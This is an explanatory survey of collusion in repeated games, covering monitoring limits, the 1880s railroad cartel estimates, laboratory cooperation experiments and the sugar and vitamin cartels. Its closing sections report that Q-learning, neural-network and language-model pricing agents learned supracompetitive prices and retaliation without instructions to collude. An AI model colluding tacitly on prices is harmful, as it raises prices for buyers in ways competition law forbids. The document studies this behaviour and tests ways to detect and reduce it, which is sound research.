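Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies to any scheme, public or private, whenever signals are noisy:

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the game when everyone complies. If a firm's profit never varied, the right-hand side would be zero and the firm would take any profitable deviation. Firms that observe one another poorly can therefore sustain collusion only if their profits fluctuate, through price wars or shifting market shares.

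Better data and more patience are substitutes in the formula. Doubling detectability relaxes the limit as much as raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.947. Firms that reset prices daily have discount factors very close to 1, but one day's sales provide less evidence about a rival's price than a month's.

Firms can also hire an outsider to collect the data and keep the results secret for a while, so that a firm doesn't know how its record looks and has less opportunity to time its cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, find that this helps patient players only a little, because the efficiency loss shrinks at the same rate with or without the secrecy.

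An analyst seldom knows the discount factor exactly. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies plans that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor. It finds that this requirement becomes more restrictive as observation worsens, because the requirement makes it difficult to get players to randomize. The two-period war in the price-setting example doesn't involve randomizing prices, and it meets this requirement. At α = 0.1, it is an equilibrium at every discount factor from 0.725 up.

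### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of Green and Porter's theory concerns the Joint Executive Committee, the railroad cartel that Rotemberg and Saloner also studied. It operated openly because cartels were legal in the United States until 1887. In a second lecture, Ellison says its three original members hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Fink set the official rate and had employees count the railroads' grain cars as they left Chicago, so everyone knew how much each railroad carried. But a railroad could secretly offer a shipper a lower rate.

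Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion when sales are public and prices are secret. They note that George Stigler had this situation in mind when he first raised the problem of unseen price cuts in 1964. It is the reverse of Green and Porter's model, in which firms see the price but not one another's output.

#### Porter's estimates

In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between collusion and price wars. The data give the amount of grain shipped each week, the official rate and whether the competing lake route was open.

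Porter estimated a demand equation and a pricing equation together. He identified the pricing equation partly from ice on the lakes, which raised demand for rail without changing how the railroads set prices. He identified demand partly from switches between collusion and price war, which changed the price without shifting shippers' demand. He dated the wars first from reports in the railroad press and then with a statistical model that inferred them from prices and quantities.

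The inferred wars explained 86% of the variation in prices instead of 32%. They covered about 28% of the weeks. Rates averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds during collusion and 16 cents during wars. In the first war the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 almost at once, which a change in costs could hardly explain. The tests clearly rejected a single pricing rule for the whole period.

Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, and say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railroads. Such a cartel colludes in about 80% of weeks.

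#### What Ellison changed

Two pricing regimes alone do not show that Green and Porter's mechanism produced them. Their theory also implies that price wars run for consecutive weeks and follow suspicious events. Porter's model treated each week's regime as an independent draw and ignored that high or low demand tends to persist. Ellison allowed both regimes and demand to persist from week to week, and let the chance of a war depend on the previous week's events.

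Both studies find that collusion raised prices greatly, but their results differ on how close the railroads came to monopoly. This is mainly because their estimates of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which shipments fall when the rate rises by 1%, are different.

| | Porter | Ellison |
|---|---|---|
| Price during collusion, relative to a war | about 1.7 times | about 1.8 times |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.8 | 1.8 |
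| Conduct during collusion (0 = price at cost, 1 = monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Pattern of wars | independent from week to week | long unbroken spells |

The conduct measure is the profit margin, as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand. If the railroads charged cost during price wars, Porter's estimates imply a collusive margin of 42% of the price. With his elasticity of 0.8, the conduct measure is about 0.34, roughly what it would be for three equal firms in a one-shot quantity game. An elasticity below 1 is puzzling for a cartel, because it could earn more by raising its price further. Ellison's higher elasticity removes the puzzle and puts the collusive price close to the monopoly level but a little below it, as Green and Porter's theory predicts.

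Ellison's estimates imply that a colluding cartel had a 97% chance of still colluding a week later, while a cartel in a price war had a 7% chance of returning to collusion. On average, collusion would last about 38 weeks and a price war about 14, and spells this long support the theory.

The evidence on triggers is weaker. Wars were somewhat more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain. Ellison also lists unexpectedly low demand as a cause in the lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, but the cause given in the lecture itself is unexpectedly high demand. Both effects are only marginally significant and too small to deter cheating. A railroad that secretly cut its rate and gained 10% of the market would have raised the probability of a war by only a few percentage points.

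Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, in which case the railroads had good reason to cheat. Periods of suspiciously high demand suggest that they sometimes did, whereas in Green and Porter's model nobody cheats. Alternatively, the cartel may have had a stronger trigger that the data do not capture well. The recorded rates are official, so a war may have begun in secret before it appeared in them. The sample contains only 8 to 11 wars, too few to decide between the two explanations.

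#### Other explanations for the wars

Rotemberg and Saloner attributed the worst of these wars to strong demand, but Ellison's study found little sign that strong demand lowered margins or made wars more frequent. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) finds that the cartel tended to lower its official rate as the reopening of the lakes to ships approached. The railroads could foresee that date, so some rate cuts may have been part of the agreement instead of punishments. Unexpected demand shocks and the entry of new railroads also mattered.

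Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, add grain prices and other transport rates to Porter's analysis. The unstable periods they find match Porter's dates. They link these periods to unexpected shocks in the grain market rather than regular demand cycles, which fits Green and Porter's model better than Rotemberg and Saloner's.

*The JEC Revisited* looks instead at the railroads' finances. It compares the railroads, which carried heavy debts, with the express companies, which were all creditors and ran a cartel in the same years without any breakdowns. The article shows in a repeated-game model that indebted firms are less likely to sustain a cartel. A comparison of two cartels cannot separate the effect of debt from other differences between the industries.

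## What people, firms and pricing programs do after a deviation

Loyal customers, rising costs or a small number of sellers can keep prices high without any threat of punishment, so a high price alone does not prove that Nash reversion sustains it. To find out, an analyst has to look at what happens after someone deviates.

The size of the response shows which punishment the players use. In the two-firm quantity game, suppose one firm raises its output from the collusive 1/4 to 3/8. If its rival still produces 1/4 in the next period, the rival is not punishing the deviation. Under Nash reversion both firms produce 1/3, and under the stick-and-carrot punishment both produce 5/12 for one period. The length of the response shows whether it could deter a deviation. One period of Nash reversion is too short to do so in this game.

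If the same players also price high when they do not expect to meet again, something other than the threat of losing future profits explains at least part of the high price.

Punishment is hard to observe among real firms, because no firm deviates when collusion works. Experimenters can ask subjects for their plans in advance or reverse some of their moves at random. With pricing programs, they can force one program to cut its price.

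### Cooperation with and without a future

Laboratory games cannot last forever, so experimenters use a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the subjects know. This probability serves as the discount factor.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with games of the same expected length whose last round the subjects knew. Subjects cooperated more when the end was random. With a continuation probability of 3/4, they cooperated four times as often as in games played once.

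*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects, most of whom played many repeated games with changing partners. By the seventh game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was below the ordinary patience threshold, compared with 49% when it was above.

The probability of another round affected cooperation much more once subjects had practice. For one set of payoffs, the survey estimates that raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. In the earliest experiments, each subject played only one game per treatment, and the effect was weak.

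The theory thus predicts fairly well when cooperation will fail, but less well when it will succeed, since about half the subjects defected even where cooperation was an equilibrium.

### Risk dominance

The ordinary threshold assumes that each player is certain the other will cooperate. A player who has doubts must also consider the loss from cooperating alone. Risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, accounts for this loss. It is based on what a player would do if the other were equally likely to choose either of two strategies. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo applied it to repeated games by comparing a grim trigger with always defecting.

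In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs are:

| | Other player uses a grim trigger | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

If the other player is equally likely to play the grim trigger or always defect, the grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when 3 + δ ≥ (5 − 4δ) + 1, or δ ≥ 3/5. The usual threshold for sustaining cooperation is 1/2. Players with a discount factor of 0.55 can therefore sustain cooperation in theory, but each would want to be at least 69% sure that the other will play the grim trigger too before trying it.

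If S is what a player earns by cooperating while the other defects, the general formula is

risk-dominance threshold = (D − C + N − S) / (D − S).

The added term, N − S, is the one-time loss from cooperating alone. It is zero for two firms that set prices for an identical product, because a firm earns nothing whether it is undercut or in a price war, so both thresholds are 1/2. In the quantity game, the loss is positive. If each firm can produce only 1/4 or 1/3, the four possible profits, in units of 1/144, are 15, 16, 18 and 20. Each is 15 more than the matching payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, so the thresholds are again 1/2 and 3/5.

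Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how well the two thresholds predict behaviour. They had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. When only one player defected, the defector earned 50 points and the cooperator 12. When both defected, each earned 25. When both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. In the table, "confidence needed" is the lowest probability of meeting a cooperative partner at which a player can expect to earn at least as much by cooperating as by defecting.

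| Continuation probability | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Ordinary threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | never pays | 10% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

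The differences were larger among experienced subjects. They cooperated in the first round 5.5% of the time when cooperation was not an equilibrium, 22% when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 71% when it was both.

The confidence needed is also a better predictor of cooperation than the distance between the discount factor and the ordinary threshold. That distance is larger in the third row (0.42) than in the fifth (0.35), but subjects cooperated much more in the fifth, where they needed less confidence.

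Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation. The survey includes two treatments with a continuation probability of 0.875 in which cooperation was risk dominant. In one, 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In the other, where the loss from cooperating alone was about ten times as large relative to the gains from mutual cooperation, no more than 35% did. An analyst who finds a discount factor between the two thresholds should expect little tacit cooperation, since subjects in the survey cooperated about as rarely in that range as in a one-shot game.

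Subjects' beliefs depended partly on luck. In the pooled data, a subject whose previous partner had started by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Ten extra rounds in the previous game raised that likelihood by about 6 percentage points.

Players can also remove doubt by talking. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) let subjects exchange messages before playing. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. The chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, although some theories predict that it undermines the threat of punishment.

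### How subjects punish

When two subjects cooperate in every round, their choices do not show how they would have responded to a defection. Researchers therefore either estimate strategies from many games or ask subjects to write down a plan that a computer can carry out.

In the survey, always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move) account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers identified strategies. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects for their plans in a game that strongly favoured cooperation, 35% chose the grim trigger, 30% chose tit-for-tat and 12% always defected.

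Tit-for-tat punishes for as long as the other player keeps defecting, so it amounts to a short reversion if the deviator goes back to cooperating. It is not subgame perfect. Suppose A defects once against B in the example game, and both then follow tit-for-tat. They take turns defecting, which gives B an average of 2.63 if δ is 0.9. B would earn 3 by overlooking the first defection, so punishing is not in B's interest.

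A prisoner's dilemma offers only one way to punish, but sellers can choose how far to cut their prices. Wright (2013), in *Punishment strategies in repeated games*, had 100 pairs of subjects set prices over the internet, with several days for each decision. In some rounds, subjects stated how they would respond to each price the other player might charge. Between 90% and 95% responded less harshly at first than a grim trigger would, and they cut their own prices more after larger deviations, although Abreu's theory does not require this. Those who played tit-for-tat had the highest future earnings.

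#### When moves go wrong

Subjects are more tolerant of defection when some moves are mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects play prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Subjects saw the move that was carried out but not the one their partner had intended. A subject who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session.

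With two players, an error occurs in 23% of rounds, so two grim-trigger players would stop cooperating after about four rounds on average, in a game expected to last eight. Most subjects avoided this by waiting for more evidence. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, subjects kept cooperating after their partner's first defection in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

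When errors were common, only an estimated 4% to 14% of players used plain grim trigger. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, about 60% used strategies that wait for two or three defections before punishing. Some of these strategies then punish permanently and others only briefly. Waiting for stronger evidence serves the same purpose as the low trigger price in Green and Porter's model.

Cooperation was also less closely tied to risk dominance than in the games without errors. Subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds when the partner's benefit was 3, 49% when it was 4, 61% when it was 5 and 59% when it was 8. Cooperation first became an equilibrium at 4 and risk dominant at 5, but it rose more between 3 and 4 than between 4 and 5. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists a successful 2016 replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues.

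### Whether a higher threshold brings more cheating

Bruttel's experiment changed the threshold but not whether collusion was an equilibrium. Forty-one pairs of students took turns setting a whole-number price between 0 and 10 for 50 rounds. If both charged the monopoly price of 5, each earned 25 points per round. A subject who undercut to 4 earned 48 at first but could expect a price war.

The threshold discount factor was 0.58 in one treatment. In the other, the more expensive seller also earned a little, which made price wars less damaging and raised the threshold to 0.78. Subjects received all their earnings at the end of the session, so Bruttel treats their discount factor as 1, above both thresholds.

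Over the first 33 rounds, pairs broke off established collusion 0.68 times on average with the lower threshold and 1.50 times with the higher one. Collusion also lasted longer with the lower threshold, 11.5 rounds against 8.7, but this difference was not statistically significant. A cheater whose rival responded as the theory predicts would lose 27 points with the lower threshold and 10 with the higher one, so subjects may have responded to the size of this loss instead of the threshold itself. An analyst who knows the discount factor can calculate the loss directly.

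In the equilibrium that Bruttel tested, a rival answers a price of 4 by dropping straight to 1, and the deviator then restores the price to 5. But no subject who faced a price of 4 chose 1, and 69% chose 3. In the price wars that followed, rivals undercut each other one step at a time for two or three rounds, stayed at the bottom for about two more and then went back to 5. In the treatment with the lower threshold, both firms charging 1 is a one-shot equilibrium, so those subjects did revert to one-shot play, but gradually and briefly.

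Subjects knew that the game would end after round 50, yet they colluded until shortly before then, with the last deviation coming on average 2 to 5 rounds before the end. Some of their cooperation must have rested on something other than the incentives in the theory of infinitely repeated games, such as trust or an expectation that the other player would not think that far ahead.

### Punishment in the sugar and vitamin cartels

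The Sugar Institute, a trade association of US sugar refiners, left detailed notes of its weekly meetings. Its Code of Ethics set rules of trade that made price cuts easier to see, but Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares.

*Rules, communication, and collusion* (2001), which is based on the meeting notes, shows two differences from the standard theory. Refiners cheated, whereas in the basic model a strong enough threat prevents all cheating. When they cheated, the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. The refiners also used the meetings to decide whether someone had cheated and to explain unusual moves before others mistook them for cheating.

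Mild retaliation can be enough to deter a price cut if rivals notice it quickly. Suppose ten equal firms sell an identical product and one secretly undercuts the rest. Each week that the others fail to notice, it earns an extra nine times its usual collusive profit. Ignoring discounting, the firms would have to sell at cost for more than nine weeks to outweigh one week's gain. If the others notice within a day, a price war of less than two weeks is enough.

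At the end of each year, members of the international vitamin cartels of the 1990s traded with one another to bring their sales back into line with the agreed market shares. A firm that had sold too much thus gave up some of the gain, while the price to customers stayed high. This is more like moving business from one firm to another than a price war.

Igami and Sugaya estimate that members of the cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene had a clear incentive to stay in them, unlike members of the vitamin C cartel, which collapsed in 1995. The other three cartels lasted until prosecutors ended them in 1999. The threat of a return to competition therefore seems to explain which cartels survived. Members settled ordinary disputes by other means, but that threat may be what persuaded them to settle.

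### What pricing programs learn

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete repeatedly in selling imperfect substitutes. The programs learned to charge well above the one-shot price, even though they could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

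The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its price too, and both returned to their earlier prices over several periods. The programs had learned a temporary punishment instead of a permanent reversion. They also earned less when they gave the future less weight, as the theory predicts.

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) interpret these results using Abreu's theory of punishment paths. They treat this interpretation as an assumption that the experiments support, not as a proven fact about Q-learning.

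#### A test with neural networks

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, repeated the exercise with neural-network programs. Each program's inputs were its own price, its rival's price, and the direction and duration of the rival's recent price changes. Across 100 training runs, the programs charged 1.65 on average, which is 38% of the way from the one-shot price of 1.47 to the price of 1.93 that maximizes joint profit.

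Banerjee then held one program's price away from its usual level for five periods and recorded the other's response.

| Change in the rival's price | Program's response |
|---|---|
| Cut of 0.16 | lowers its price by 0.057 |
| Cut of 0.24 | lowers its price by 0.074 |
| Rise of 0.16 | raises its price by 0.099 |
| Rise of 0.24 | raises its price by 0.066 |

Banerjee concludes that the programs punish price cuts and accept price rises, as colluding firms should. But the responses in the table do not by themselves show a punishment. A seller that cared only about current profit would move its price in the same directions, because a cheaper rival makes a lower price more profitable. In Banerjee's market, that seller's best price falls by about 0.07 after the smaller cut and 0.10 after the larger one, and the programs cut their prices by no more than that.

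A more informative test by Banerjee started from a high price, forced one program to undercut the other, and then let both play on. The program that undercut gained at first but lost more in the following periods, so the cut was unprofitable, as it must be for a threat to sustain a price.

Banerjee also introduced an order book, in which buyers commit in advance to buy from a seller that cuts its price far enough, so a deviator keeps some of its sales even if rivals retaliate. The same price cut then became profitable, and programs trained under this rule charged 6% more than the one-shot price instead of 12%. This supports the idea that the threat of retaliation held up part of the original price, although guaranteed sales may also make price cuts more attractive from the start.

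#### Language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The paper traces part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting price wars. Nash reversion relies on the same motive, but the agents may have acquired it from text about business instead of from being punished.

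### High prices without any threat

Programs may also charge high prices because they have failed to learn what is profitable. Sivachandran and Paleja cite studies by Hansen and colleagues and by Asker and colleagues in which even simple pricing programs reach prices above the competitive level.

Banerjee's market shows how this could happen. If both sellers charge the one-shot price of 1.47 and one of them tries 1.65, its profit falls by 11%. If both happen to try 1.65 at the same time, each earns 29% more. Programs whose experiments often coincide could therefore estimate that the high price is more profitable. No threat of punishment sustains that price, and either program could profit from a price cut that it has not yet learned to make.

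Another objection is that some apparent punishments may be a general reaction to unfamiliar prices. According to Banerjee, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that the standard Q-learning program also punishes a rival for raising its price, which a colluding firm has no reason to do.

Sivachandran and Paleja offer evidence for the other side by removing the threats during training. They measure how much a program's behaviour after a rival defects differs from its behaviour after cooperation. A program that always plays the one-shot equilibrium scores zero, while one that enforces collusion must score above a minimum. In the example prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum is about 0.04, because a change of 4 percentage points in every later period is the smallest that could cancel a defector's gain of 2.

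They then subtract a penalty proportional to this score from a program's reward. They prove that a large enough penalty prevents learning from settling on collusion that depends on threats. In their experiments, the method substantially reduced collusion in price and quantity games.

If high prices came only from poor learning, penalizing reactions to rivals should do little to lower them. However, the method also steers programs towards the competitive outcome, which could lower prices whatever their cause. The score also has the same weakness as Banerjee's first test, because a seller that merely adjusts to its rival's latest price would score above zero.

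Data from real markets have not settled the question. Sivachandran and Paleja cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found higher margins in local markets with two stations when both had adopted pricing software. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have failed to learn that cutting prices would pay. An investigator with access to the software could find out by running the two programs against each other, forcing one to cut its price and measuring its profit until prices recover. If the cut pays even after the rival responds, the threat of punishment is not keeping the price high.
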